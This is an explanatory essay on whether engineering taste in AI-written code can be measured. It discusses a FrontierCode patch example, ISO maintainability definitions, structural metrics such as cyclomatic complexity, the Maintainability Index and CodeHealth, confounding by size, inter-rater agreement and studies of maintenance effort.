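# Can engineering taste in AI-written software be measured?

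## What engineering taste means and what measuring it requires

Engineering taste is the ability to choose designs and write code that will prove easy to understand and change. Programmers usually bring it up when two programs both work but one is much easier to extend. The term covers the maintainability of the code, the author's judgment in choosing its structure, and how closely it follows the conventions of its language and project. People have argued for decades about whether anyone can measure taste. The question matters more now that language models write a great deal of code that passes its tests, because tests check what a program does today rather than how hard it will be to maintain.

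### Two patches with the same output

A small example comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark in which the maintainers of open-source projects write the criteria for grading AI-written code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in jsonschema, a C++ project. The program printed warnings from various places in its code, and the task was to route them all through one new helper function, `LOG_WARNING()`. The helper had to add the prefix `warning:` automatically and print to standard error (`std::cerr` in C++), the channel command-line programs use for messages about problems, regardless of the program's `--verbose` setting.

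Some of the warnings run over several lines. For these, the grading criteria required a single call that carries the whole message:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, consistently wrote something else:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

The helper prints its prefix and returns an output stream, and the `<<` operator writes text to that stream. The stream is currently `std::cerr`, so both versions write the same characters to standard error in the same order. A test of this feature runs the program, captures standard error and compares it with the expected text. Both patches pass, and more tests of this kind would not distinguish them because no input makes their outputs differ.

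The difference appears only when somebody edits the helper. Suppose the maintainer later decides to send warnings to a log file. The helper is declared to return an output stream, not specifically `std::cerr`, so the maintainer edits only the helper. The single-call version then writes each whole message to the file, but the version from Opus writes only the opening line there and still prints the remaining lines to the terminal, without a prefix or context. Similarly, a new `--quiet` option would suppress the opening line but not the rest. To fix this, the maintainer has to find every direct use of `std::cerr` in the code and decide which ones print the later lines of a warning.

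Programmers call this coupling. Kent Beck's *Coupling* (2022) takes the term from Edward Yourdon and Larry Constantine, who studied what made some programs so expensive and noticed that in those programs a change to one element forced changes to others. Beck describes two elements as coupled "with respect to a particular change". In both patches, rewording the prefix means editing only the helper, and renaming the helper means editing every call. The patches require different edits only if the maintainer changes where the warnings go or whether they appear. If that never happens, the version from Opus creates no extra work.

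The model's choice is partly defensible, because the instructions were to use the helper in every instance of a `warning:` message, and the model used it wherever that prefix appears. But the instructions also opened with the word "encapsulate", which an experienced programmer would take to mean that the rest of the code should no longer depend on where warnings go. To choose correctly, the model had to infer the purpose of the request.

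### Maintainability and the terms around it

The closest thing to an official definition is the one for maintainability in ISO/IEC 25010, the international standard for software product quality. *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024), from the Bureau of Indian Standards, reproduces the standard's 2023 text without changes. It defines maintainability as a product's capability to be modified effectively and efficiently by its intended maintainers, and divides it into five parts. Modularity limits how far a change to one component affects the others, and the second patch falls short on this part. Reusability means the product can be used in more than one system or in building something new. Analysability means maintainers can estimate what a change will affect, diagnose a failure and find the parts to modify before they edit anything. Modifiability means the product can be changed without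 introducing defects or reducing its existing quality. Testability means an objective, feasible test can determine whether the product meets a requirement.

The standard lists eight of its nine quality characteristics as influencing quality for a product's primary users. The exception is maintainability, which affects the people who maintain the product. This partly explains why tests written from the user's point of view miss it.

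The definition also depends on who the intended maintainers are. Increasingly they include coding agents, AI systems that read, edit and run code over many steps, and some people conclude that the whole subject will soon be obsolete. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?* reports the view that source code is becoming the new assembly language, produced by machines and inspected by no one. The essay responds that people still have to debug and audit code, and that good code is also easier for agents to understand and spares them unnecessary context. Beck's experience with AI tools, described in *Augmented Coding & Design*, supports the point about agents. The tool kept adding features without cleaning up the design, until it would run for hours without managing to implement the next one. This is one programmer's account of the tools at one time, and stronger models can presumably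 add more features before they get stuck. Still, it suggests that bad structure hinders agents too, perhaps in different places than it hinders people.

A note in the standard allows maintainability to be read either as a property of the product or as the quality that maintainers experience when they work on it. The two readings require different kinds of measures, and the draft companion standard on measurement, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), contains both. One measure is the share of modules whose cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a piece of code, roughly one plus the number of decision points) stays under a chosen threshold. Another is the share of modules that conform to the project's coding rules. A third compares how long modifications took with how long they were expected to take.

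These three measures give different results on the two patches. The complexity score is identical, because neither way of printing a long warning contains a decision point. Coding-rule conformity distinguishes them only if somebody has already written a rule against using `std::cerr` outside the helper. Modification time distinguishes them, but only after a maintainer has tried to redirect the warnings. The time taken must then be compared with an expected time, which somebody has to estimate from past projects or industry averages.

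Design judgment is the part of taste that applies before any of this is known. It means choosing well among several working structures by weighing what might be needed later. Suppose that redirecting the warnings would take an extra hour with the second patch, and that there is a one in ten chance anyone will ever want to. The second patch therefore adds an expected six minutes of work. The other patch takes no longer to write, so it is the better choice at any probability above zero. Most design decisions are less one-sided. A flexible plug-in system that would save the same hour at the same odds is not worth building if it takes twenty minutes, and a programmer who builds it anyway shows poor judgment by overbuilding.

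Idiomatic code is written the way experienced users of a language, or regular contributors to a project, would write it. Lu and colleagues call the single chained call the idiomatic one, and in this case it is also sound design, but idiomatic code isn't always better designed. Some idioms are only conventions, which are useful because they avoid surprising the reader.

Technical debt is the name for design shortcuts that save effort now and make later changes harder. Each stray `std::cerr` line in the second patch is a very small debt, because it would have to be edited if the warnings were ever sent somewhere else. Programmers remove debt by refactoring, which means changing the structure of code without changing what it does. Turning the second patch into the first would be refactoring in this strict sense, because the output would stay the same. Beck alternates between adding a feature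 and improving the structure, and compares the rhythm to breathing. *Augmented Coding & Design* argues that AI tools only inhale, meaning that they keep adding code without improving its structure. Given a giant function, the tool adds another twenty lines to it. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, based on work with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, gives a rough idea of how much work this creates. In one session, the agent wrote a few hundred lines in half an hour, and then needed four hours of prompting to shorten and simplify them.

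### Four views of what taste is

People who agree on all these words can still disagree about what taste consists of, and so about what would count as measuring it.

One position is that much of engineering taste concerns structure that a program can count. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?* says there are many valid ways to write code but wide consensus on the general principles, which are to avoid very large functions, duplicated code, and needlessly deep class hierarchies or chains of calls. Its list of faults in AI-written code includes many that can be counted, such as functions with ten to twenty arguments, files of more than 10,000 lines, and unexplained constants. On this view, a measurement is a number computed from the source code, and according to the essay, many aspects of quality are probably checkable enough that AI companies could train models on them. Such numbers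 are appealing because they are easy to compute and anyone can recompute them. But the same list includes faults that no simple counter would find, such as abstractions that fit the problem domain badly and invented terms that a reader cannot decode. The fault in the `LOG_WARNING()` patch is between these two kinds, because it is easy to count once an expert has said what to look for.

Others define taste by expert judgment. FrontierCode treats good code as code the maintainer would merge, meaning accept into the project. Lu and colleagues had maintainers define what "mergeable" means in their own repositories and divide their criteria into blockers, which would stop a merge, and non-blockers, such as style and readability, which would not necessarily stop one. The single chained call was a blocker. On this approach, the measure of a patch is an expert's verdict or the share of an expert's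 written criteria that the patch meets. This can capture things that tests miss. Lu and colleagues cite experiments by the evaluation group METR in which models with high benchmark scores often produced patches that maintainers would not accept. They concede that writing such criteria is inherently subjective, so anyone who defines taste by expert opinion needs to say what happens when experts disagree.

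Beck's position is economic. Yourdon and Constantine held that the goal of software design is to minimise the cost of software, and Beck (2022), in *Constantine's Equivalence*, asks which costs those are. As a young programmer Beck heard with alarm that maintenance took up as much as 70 percent of development cost. Beck now considers that figure far too low, since a team can release something useful after spending only a few percent of what the software will eventually cost. Nearly everything after that is change. The full chain of reasoning appears in Beck's *Theory* (2025):

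cost(software) ≈ cost(change) ≈ cost(big changes) ≈ coupling

The middle step means that a few big changes account for most of the cost, and the last step means that changes grow big because one edit forces others. Anyone who accepts this would measure taste by the hours that later changes take, the number of places they touch and the defects they introduce. The timing and likelihood of costs matter too. In *Conclusion*, Beck (2022) lists questions to ask before tidying a piece of code, including whether the tidying will make costs smaller, later or less likely.

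If the whole chain held, one could predict future costs by counting coupling today. But each link is an empirical claim, and the last is especially difficult because coupling exists with respect to a particular change. A tool that counts it from the source code alone has to assume which changes are coming. The summary of Beck's talk *Features With Futures* (2026) describes the general problem: "Features are legible. Futures are invisible (until they aren't)."

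In *What is "good taste" in software engineering?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that nearly every engineering decision is a tradeoff, such as speed against readability or resilience against simplicity. He defines an engineer's taste as the set of values the engineer ranks highest. Engineers with good taste can adopt the values that fit the current project, while bad taste is mostly inflexibility. For example, an engineer might apply a favourite remedy to an internal metrics dashboard, giving it near-perfect uptime but making it impossible for a junior colleague to understand. Inflexible engineers make good decisions only when a project happens to suit their preferences. Goedecke himself prefers the functions `map` and `filter` to hand-written loops and has technical reasons for this, but he declines to call programmers who prefer loops less skilled, since the designers of the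 Go language left those functions out on principle.

This account sets the most demanding standard of evidence. Goedecke argues that toy problems cannot test for taste because they have no surrounding project for the engineer's values to fit. Evidence of taste would be a record of success on different kinds of real projects or, for someone with little say in the design, a record of having agreed with the decisions on the projects that went well. A human engineer needs a large part of a career to build such a record. An AI model can work on hundreds of projects at once, so variety is easier to get, but projects succeed and fail for many reasons besides the taste of whoever wrote the code.

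These positions overlap. A maintainer who judges a patch for their own repository applies that project's priorities, so FrontierCode draws on Goedecke's idea as well as on expert opinion. If taste is the ability to write code that will prove easy to understand and change, then Beck's criterion is the most direct test, because it looks at the later changes that structural counts and expert verdicts only try to predict. Which changes are worth preparing for depends on the project's priorities.

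### Proxies and validity

Nobody can observe maintainability directly on the day code is written, so every measure taken that day is a proxy, a countable stand-in. In *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI*, a review of metrics for research software, Malviya-Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2026) distinguish constructs, indicators and metrics. A construct is the abstract property of interest, such as maintainability. An indicator is an observable signal that people believe to be related to the construct. A metric is a defined, repeatable computation that gives the indicator a value. Their example is the number of stars that users give a project on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The count is exact, but that doesn't show whether stars indicate scientific impact.

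Validity is the degree to which a measure captures the quality it is meant to capture. The score from the complexity measure in the ISO/IEC draft can improve even when the code does not. The score is one minus the share of modules whose complexity exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 10, a single module containing one function with twelve decision points has a complexity of 13 and scores 0. Splitting the function into three modules with four decisions each gives each module a complexity of 5 and raises the score to 1. A reader still has to follow twelve decisions, and now has to move between three modules to do so. The code has probably improved if the splits follow natural divisions in the problem and probably got worse if they were made wherever was convenient, but the score is 1 either way. Training a model to raise this score would therefore not reward it for finding the natural divisions.

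Checking a proxy's validity means comparing it with what it stands for, for instance by testing whether code with better scores later took less time to change. Malviya-Thakur and colleagues find that many quality metrics are easy to automate but vary in how well they predict maintenance outcomes, and that the metrics carry over well within one language and domain but poorly across them. Going without unit tests is bad engineering in a shared library but not in an exploratory notebook. A measure can therefore be valid for one use and not another, so evidence from one kind of software may not apply to a different kind.

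### Reliability and Cohen's kappa

A separate question is whether a measure is reliable, meaning that it gives the same result when someone repeats it. A line counter is perfectly reliable but may not measure taste at all. A language model that grades code in place of a human reviewer can also be reliable but wrong, if it returns the same mistaken verdict every time. For expert ratings, low reliability is the more damaging problem. If a patch's grade depends mostly on which reviewer graded it, the grade cannot closely reflect anything about the patch itself.

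For judgments by people, the usual check is inter-rater agreement, and the raw percentage flatters it. Suppose two reviewers each look at the same 100 patches, each approve 70, and give the same verdict on 70. That sounds respectable. But reviewers who approve most things will often agree by accident. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would approve a given patch with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both would reject it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.58. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the reviewers covered:

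kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.29

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The breakdown of verdicts makes the value of 0.29 less surprising. The figures imply that both reviewers approved 55 patches, both rejected 15, and they disagreed on 30. Of the 45 patches that at least one reviewer rejected, both rejected a third.

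The same 70 percent agreement can mean quite different things, depending on how readily the reviewers approve:

| Patches each reviewer approves | Both approve | Both reject | Split | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 35 | 35 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 70 of 100 | 55 | 15 | 30 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 85 of 100 | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0.745 | −0.18 |

In the last row, the reviewers never reject the same patch. If a study of code review reports only the percentage of agreement, readers can't tell these cases apart.

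A high kappa does not show that the ratings are valid, since two reviewers trained on the same team may share a preference that has no effect on how hard the code is to change later. The meaning of a low kappa depends on how taste is defined. If taste is defined as what experts agree on, a kappa of 0.29 means there is little taste to measure. On Beck's account, one of the two reviewers may be the better forecaster, and later changes to the code would show which. Goedecke would want to know whether the reviewers had the same project in mind, because two good engineers with different priorities should disagree about some patches.

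## Structural metrics and the effort of maintaining code

Later changes to the code can show which of two reviewers forecasts better, and they can test a metric computed from source code in the same way. Tools compute these metrics in seconds and give the same result every time, so reliability is rarely in doubt, but validity is harder to establish. Since the 1990s, researchers have compared the metrics with recorded faults and working hours, and the results depend heavily on whether and how they control for code length.

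### How the scores work

Thomas McCabe proposed cyclomatic complexity in 1976. He represented a function as a graph in which each node is a block of statements and each edge is a possible jump from one block to another. A graph with E edges and N nodes has a complexity of E − N + 2. For ordinary code, this equals the number of decisions plus one, however the decisions are arranged. Ten `if` statements score 11 whether they are in a row or nested inside one another, although most people find the nested version much harder to follow. Newer measures still build on this count, including the erosion score in SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own code.

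The Maintainability Index combines complexity with size. Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister introduced it in 1992. According to NDepend's *Maintainability Index*, they wanted to help Hewlett-Packard predict how hard an unfamiliar codebase would be to maintain before assigning engineers to it. Microsoft's *Maintainability Index Range and Meaning* (2007) gives the formula as:

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln(V) − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln(LOC)

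Here ln is the natural logarithm, G is cyclomatic complexity and LOC is the number of lines of code. V is the Halstead volume, which measures how much text a function contains, adjusted for the size of its vocabulary. It is the total number of operators (such as `+` or `if`) and operands (such as variables or constants), counting repeats, multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct ones. In NDepend's example, a small function that tests for leap years has 22 occurrences of 12 distinct operators and operands, so V = 22 × log₂ 12 ≈ 79.

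Suppose a larger function has a volume of 1000, a complexity of 10 and a length of 50 lines. The formula gives 171 − 35.9 − 2.3 − 63.4, or about 69. Halving each ingredient in turn shows how much weight it carries:

| | V | G | LOC | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original function | 1000 | 10 | 50 | 69.4 |
| Half the complexity | 1000 | 5 | 50 | 70.6 |
| Half the volume | 500 | 10 | 50 | 73.0 |
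| Half the length | 1000 | 10 | 25 | 80.6 |

For functions of this size, the index is mostly a transformed line count. Halving the function's length adds about 11 points, while halving its complexity adds about 1 and removing every decision adds only 2. If the tool counts physical lines, a programmer could gain the 11 points by putting two statements on each line, which would make the code harder to read.

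The odd-looking coefficients come from curve fitting. The developers of an early version built about 50 regression models and kept the one that "seemed most applicable", according to a 1994 paper quoted in yegor256's lecture slides, *Maintainability Index*. NDepend describes the data as a set of C and Pascal systems, so the same weights may not suit a web application in 2026. Microsoft kept the weights but set negative scores to zero and rescaled the rest to run from 0 to 100. The example function scores 41 on that scale.

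The index doesn't help distinguish the two `LOG_WARNING()` patches. They have the same length and complexity, and the stray `std::cerr` changes the volume so little that the scores would differ by a small fraction of a point.

CodeHealth is a commercial score from the company CodeScene. Its tool searches each file for code smells (25 of them for Python), such as deeply nested logic, duplicated code and functions that do too many things, and combines their number and severity into a score from 1 (worst) to 10. The score can therefore register nesting and duplication, which cyclomatic complexity misses. But the formula is proprietary, so outsiders cannot recompute the score from a published definition. The threshold for a healthy file has also risen from 8 in *Code Red* (Tornhill and Borg, 2022) to 9 in newer work by the same group. CodeScene's staff had set the earlier limits using a library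 of code they had scored by hand. CodeHealth does well when compared with expert ratings of maintainability in the benchmark *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (2024), but those ratings are themselves a proxy for later effort.

### Size as a confounder

Many early validation studies measured some structural property of each class in a system (a class is a unit that bundles data with the functions that use it), counted the faults later found there, and reported a correlation between the two. El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999) pointed out in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* that almost none of these studies had controlled for class size. Longer classes have more room for faults, and they tend to have more methods and more connections to other classes. A metric could therefore predict faults only because it correlates with length.

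They illustrate the problem with invented data on 220 classes. The odds ratio in the last column is the odds that a highly coupled class is faulty, divided by the odds for a class with low coupling. A ratio of 1 means coupling makes no difference.

| | High coupling: faulty / sound | Low coupling: faulty / sound | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes | 91 / 19 | 19 / 91 | 22.9 |
| Large classes only | 90 / 9 | 10 / 1 | 1.0 |
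| Small classes only | 1 / 10 | 9 / 90 | 1.0 |

Ten in eleven large classes are faulty, and one in eleven small classes is, whether their coupling is high or low. Highly coupled classes are faulty more often in the first row, which combines both sizes, because nearly all of them are large.

El Emam and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real software, using 174 classes written by 14 programmers for a C++ telecommunications framework. Failures reported by users had led to the discovery of 192 faults in 70 of the classes. Four metrics predicted which classes were faulty, but only when the analysis left out class size. The last two columns below show how the odds of a fault change when a metric rises by one standard deviation.

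| Metric | Correlation with lines of code | Odds ratio, ignoring size | Odds ratio, adjusting for size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted methods per class | 0.88 | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| Methods that a call to the class can trigger | 0.88 | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| Methods added to those inherited | 0.86 | 1.98 | 0.97 |
| Other classes it is coupled to | 0.46 | 1.39 | 1.02 |

After the adjustment for size, none of the four ratios differed from 1 by more than chance could explain, while a one-standard-deviation increase in size still at least roughly doubled the odds of a fault. The bottom row, a count of coupling taken from the source code, is relevant to Beck's argument that coupling drives the cost of software. In this system, that count added nothing to a line count as a predictor of faults. This does not refute Beck, because his concern is the cost of changes, about which El Emam and colleagues made no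 claim. They also expected that some metrics would still predict faults in other systems after the same adjustment. When they reanalysed another team's data on 32 C++ classes, several measures taken from the design still predicted defects after adjustment for length.

The work appeared in a journal in 2001 and became a standard warning. Wilson (2011), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-Oriented Metrics*, reviews it alongside a larger study of open-source software by Israel Herraiz and Ahmed Hassan. That study found that complexity metrics for C source files correlated so strongly with lines of code that they added no further information.

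In *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"* (2003), William Evanco objected to adjusting design metrics for class size. He argued that a confounder must causally precede the variable it distorts, and that size does not precede many of these metrics. The objection has merit. Suppose a poor design makes a programmer write twice as much code, and the extra code contains extra faults. The design caused those faults, but comparing only classes of equal length would hide its effect. Adjusting for size shows whether a metric adds information beyond a line count, which someone choosing a measuring tool needs to know. It does not settle whether good structure matters, because good structure may help partly by reducing the amount of code.

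### Recorded maintenance time

Faults are an indirect sign of maintainability. Timing programmers as they change code is a more direct test. Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues did this in *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, using four web-based information systems written in Java, each built by a different company to the same specification. The systems ranged from about 5,000 to 27,000 lines. All four needed repairs after their underlying platform changed, and users also wanted a new kind of report.

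The researchers hired six professional developers for three to four weeks. Each was to carry out the same three tasks on one system and then repeat them on a second. A plug-in in the programming environment recorded how long they spent on each file. Two detection tools had already searched the files for smells and found 12 kinds. The researchers then tried to explain the time per file by regression. Each model in this table also takes account of the developer, the system and whether it was the developer's first or second round:

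| What the model adds | Variation in time explained (adjusted R²) |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.15 |
| The 12 smells | 0.36 |
| File size | 0.38 |
| The 12 smells and file size | 0.42 |
| File size and number of changes | 0.58 |
| The 12 smells, file size and number of changes | 0.58 |

File size alone predicted effort slightly better than all 12 smells together. Once the model included size and the number of changes, adding the smells did not improve it at all. Feature Envy, in which a method mostly uses another class's data, had at first seemed clearly to increase effort. Its effect shrank when the model included size and was practically zero in the full model. None of the 12 smells predicted extra effort in that model, and Refused Bequest, in which a subclass makes little use of what it inherits, was associated with less effort.

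This is strong evidence against treating a smell count as a measure of future maintenance effort, partly because the outcome was recorded working time. But the design may hide some of the harm, because one model holds constant the number of changes, meaning the revisions developers saved while doing the tasks. If a tangled file takes more attempts to get right, those attempts are part of the harm, and this model leaves them out. The model that includes size but not revisions avoids this problem. In that model, Feature Envy still predicted extra time (p = 0.041), but that is weak support when a study tests 12 smells at once. If none of them had any effect, the chance of at least one result that extreme would still be roughly 40 percent.

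Analysing effort file by file may hide more of the effect of code smells. Shotgun Surgery is the smell in which one change forces small edits to many classes. The extra effort appears as a few minutes in each of many files, some of which may not have the smell themselves. A file-by-file regression is poorly suited to detecting this effort, even though it is the kind Beck emphasises. About a third of the recorded hours also went into new files, which could not have had any smells when the work began.

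Another reply, proposed in *Do Code Smells Impact the Effort of Different Maintenance Programming Activities?* (2016), is that measuring effort as total time per file lumps together reading, editing, searching and navigating, and smells may affect some of these more than others. That is plausible, though someone paying for maintenance mostly cares about the total. The more recent review *Code Smell Severity in Predictive Modeling* covers 38 studies and finds that design-level smells are associated with faults more consistently than smells inside single methods. Evidence that smells have an independent effect on directly measured effort remains inconsistent.

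Much of the effort in maintenance is understanding code before changing it, and some researchers have tested metrics against that step alone. In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, Simone Scalabrino and colleagues collected 444 evaluations of Java methods from 63 developers, recording whether the developers thought they understood a method, how well they answered questions about it and how long they took. They tested 121 metrics covering the code, its documentation and the developers' experience, and none captured understandability by itself.

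Asher Trockman and colleagues (2018) replied in *"Automatically Assessing Code Understandability" Reanalyzed* that nobody should expect a single metric to measure understandability. They fitted models that combined several features to data from the first round of the experiment, which had 46 developers. Some features of syntax and documentation had small but statistically significant correlations with understanding, and a classifier built from such features separated easy code from hard code slightly better than chance. They concluded that a useful metric might be feasible with more data. Scalabrino and colleagues also found that combining metrics worked better than using one, though not well enough for practical use. The two groups disagree mainly about how likely a useful metric is. Both found a weak signal, and neither had a score that could predict which of two patches a team would understand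 faster.

### Defects and development time in company code

*Code Red* reports the most striking numbers in favour of structural metrics. Tornhill and Borg studied 30,737 files from 39 commercial codebases, with six to twelve months of data from each codebase. They grouped the files by CodeHealth and compared the groups using records from Jira, a system for tracking tasks and bugs.

| | Healthy | Warning | Alert |
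|---|---|---|---|
| Number of files | 27,352 | 3,035 | 350 |
| Defects per file | 0.25 | 0.94 | 3.70 |
| Average time per task (days) | 5.4 | 9.7 | 12.2 |
| Average of the longest task on each file (days) | 10.5 | 23.6 | 90.2 |

Files in the worst CodeHealth group had 15 times as many defects as healthy files. Tasks that touched them took 124 percent longer on average, and the longest took about nine times as long as the longest task in healthy files. If low CodeHealth caused all of these differences, the case for cleaning up bad files would be very strong.

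File size is again a problem. The defect figures are per file and are not adjusted for file length. If alert files were on average 15 times as long as healthy ones, both groups would have the same number of defects per line. The real difference in length is probably smaller, but smells such as very large classes and methods make it likely that alert files are much longer. Tornhill and Borg report that average task time correlated at −0.58 with CodeHealth and only 0.13 with the lines added to a file, which suggests that CodeHealth contains information that their line count lacks. However, they compared two separate correlations, whereas El Emam and colleagues recommended putting both variables into one model.

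The time measure has its own weaknesses. It runs from when a developer marks a task as in progress until the code is saved to the shared repository, so it includes nights, meetings and other work. A task that changes several files counts the same time for each, however the work was divided between them. The ninefold figure for the longest task is especially hard to interpret because alert files have more defects and so presumably more tasks. A file with more tasks is more likely to have one that takes unusually long, even if its typical task takes no longer.

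It is also unclear what causes what. Tornhill and Borg accept that repeated bug fixing may have damaged the code, and they call for controlled trials. The hardest parts of a product may also both score badly and take longer to change. A pricing engine with many exceptions would be slow to change even if someone with excellent taste had written it.

Finally, CodeScene had an interest in the result. Tornhill works for the company, Borg later joined it, and the codebases belonged to its customers. The paper does not name the customers or disclose how Tornhill and Borg selected the codebases. They published anonymised data, so others can check the calculations but not the selection. The results are good evidence that problems are concentrated in files with low CodeHealth, but much weaker evidence about how far those problems would decrease if a team raised the scores.

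### Predicted and actual repair time

Some tools express code quality as repair time. SonarQube, a widely used program that checks code against a long list of rules, attaches an estimated repair time to each violation and adds up the estimates to get a figure for technical debt. A manager may read, for example, that a system carries 40 days of debt. Unlike a count of code smells, this figure is a prediction that anyone can check by timing the repairs.

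For *On the Accuracy of SonarQube Technical Debt Remediation Time* (2019), Nyyti Saarimäki and colleagues asked 65 novice developers to fix violations in 15 open-source Java projects and compared the time they took with SonarQube's estimates. SonarQube generally overestimated the time needed. Its estimates were most accurate for code smells and least accurate for bugs. Experienced developers would probably have been faster than novices, so the overestimate might be larger for them.

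The main problem, which better estimates would not solve, is that repair time is the wrong thing to measure. In the language of debt, it is the principal, the work needed to remove a flaw. A bad design burdens its owners through the interest, the extra work on every later change for as long as the flaw remains. The two can be very different. Replacing the stray `std::cerr` takes a minute whether or not anyone ever redirects the warnings. A clumsy data format at the centre of a system might take a month to replace and add an hour to every feature, while an equally clumsy format in a module nobody touches adds nothing. Measuring interest would require knowing how long the same changes would have taken in a cleaner version of the system, which rarely exists.

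Tornhill and Borg describe an earlier study by Valentina Lenarduzzi and colleagues, which found no evidence that SonarQube violations, whether one or many, affected how long Jira issues took from request to completion. That time includes waiting in a queue, so it may be too crude a measure to show a modest effect. Still, the number of rule violations is a poor basis for predicting delivery times.

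### Structural metrics applied to AI-written code

Research on AI-written code relies heavily on these metrics. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviewed 24 empirical studies, mostly of tools such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. Eighteen measured whether the code worked, 13 looked at security and 12 at maintainability or related qualities. The studies of maintainability generally used an analysis tool to count code smells or rule violations, or to estimate technical debt. They inferred from the results how hard the code would be to maintain, without observing anyone maintaining it.

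When a study reports that a model's code has more smells than human code, its conclusion about maintenance depends on a link between smells and effort that Sjøberg and colleagues did not find after adjusting for size. What evidence there is for that link comes from code written by human programmers. If a model writes tidy, short functions around a badly chosen design, its code could have few smells and still take a lot of effort to change later.

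Studies of complete AI-generated projects give a better idea of what the tools find. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026) used Cursor, a programming environment with a built-in coding agent, to create ten applications, including an online shop, a social app and a point-of-sale system. One of the researchers guided the agent feature by feature without writing any code. The projects averaged about 17,000 lines and met an average of 91 percent of their requirements in manual checks.

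CodeScene's tool reported 1,305 design issues in the ten projects. The most common were duplicated code, with 383 cases, and overly complex methods, with 377. In a vocabulary app that generates easy, medium and hard quizzes, the agent wrote separate methods for each difficulty, with about 150 lines of repeated code and only 30 unique lines. This duplication matches Beck's criterion closely, because a likely change, such as fixing a bug in the repeated logic, has to be made in three places. The connection is looser for a 206-line method for finding discounts, which the researchers single out. Nineteen of its statements only write messages to a log, which makes the method longer without making its logic harder.

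SonarQube initially reported 4,805 issues. Kashif and colleagues checked them by hand and discarded 1,612, about a third, as false alarms. For example, SonarQube flagged underscores in class names in a plug-in for WordPress, the website-building system, but WordPress's guidance recommends them because they help prevent name clashes. An agent that followed the project's conventions would have lost points for doing so. The researchers discarded only warnings that clearly contradicted a technology's documentation, so the remaining 3,193 may include others that an experienced maintainer would ignore.

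The two tools also rank the projects differently. The blog website has the most SonarQube issues (584) but only 116 from CodeScene. The CV builder has the most CodeScene issues (217), yet SonarQube found fewer problems there than in most of the other projects. The three largest projects also have the three highest CodeScene counts. Across all ten projects, CodeScene found about 8 issues per thousand lines and SonarQube about 19, but without comparable projects by human teams, we can't tell whether those rates are high. The study establishes that the agent produced working software with a lot of repetition in it. Nobody went on to maintain the applications, so the "long-term maintainability" risks that the researchers describe are a reasonable but untested forecast.

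CodeHealth is already a target for AI tools as well as a measure of their output. *ACE* (Tornhill, Hagatulah and colleagues, 2025) describes a CodeScene product that uses language models to refactor smelly code and then filters the results. It discards a suggestion if the smell remains or CodeHealth has fallen, and runs further checks for changes in behaviour. In an earlier test by the same company, the best model's refactorings were correct only 37 percent of the time. After filtering, 98 percent of the surviving suggestions preserved behaviour and improved CodeHealth, and the tool could offer such a suggestion for about half of the smells. The gain in correctness is useful, but the claim of improvement is partly circular, because the tool uses CodeHealth both to select the suggestions and to grade them. Showing that the selected code is easier to work with would require a separate measure,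 such as the time needed for the next change.

### Agents as the maintainers

All these metrics are meant to measure how difficult code is for people to work with. ISO defines maintainability relative to the intended maintainers, so a score that is valid for people may not be valid for coding agents. Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, tested whether CodeHealth predicts how often AI models break code when they refactor it.

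The researchers took 5,000 Python solutions to programming-competition problems, half of them healthy and half not. Every solution had 60 to 120 lines of code, had at least one code smell, and passed its tests. The researchers asked five medium-sized models that anyone can download to refactor the code for maintainability. They gave a random 1,000 of the programs to a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and to Claude Code, a coding agent running the same model. They then ran the tests again, and any failure meant the refactoring had broken the program.

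| | Broken, healthy code | Broken, unhealthy code | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 | 53.5% | 62.8% | 9.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 44.3% | 59.4% | 15.1 |
| GLM-4 | 39.9% | 50.0% | 10.2 |
| gpt-oss | 35.9% | 47.0% | 11.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.3% | 27.8% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% | 2.7 |
| Claude Code | 3.8% | 5.2% | 1.4 |

All five medium-sized models broke healthy code significantly less often than unhealthy code. For Sonnet and Claude Code, the difference was in the same direction but small enough to be chance. Borg and colleagues conclude that human-friendly code also suits AI tools. The data support this for the weaker models, though CodeHealth is of little use for predicting individual failures. The researchers trained simple decision trees on CodeHealth, program length and perplexity (a measure of how predictable the code is to a language model).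 The trees scored between 0.54 and 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. CodeHealth was the most informative of the three inputs, but the researchers had deliberately kept all the programs close in size, so length was unlikely to predict much. That choice makes the comparison between healthy and unhealthy code more convincing but weakens the comparison of CodeHealth with length.

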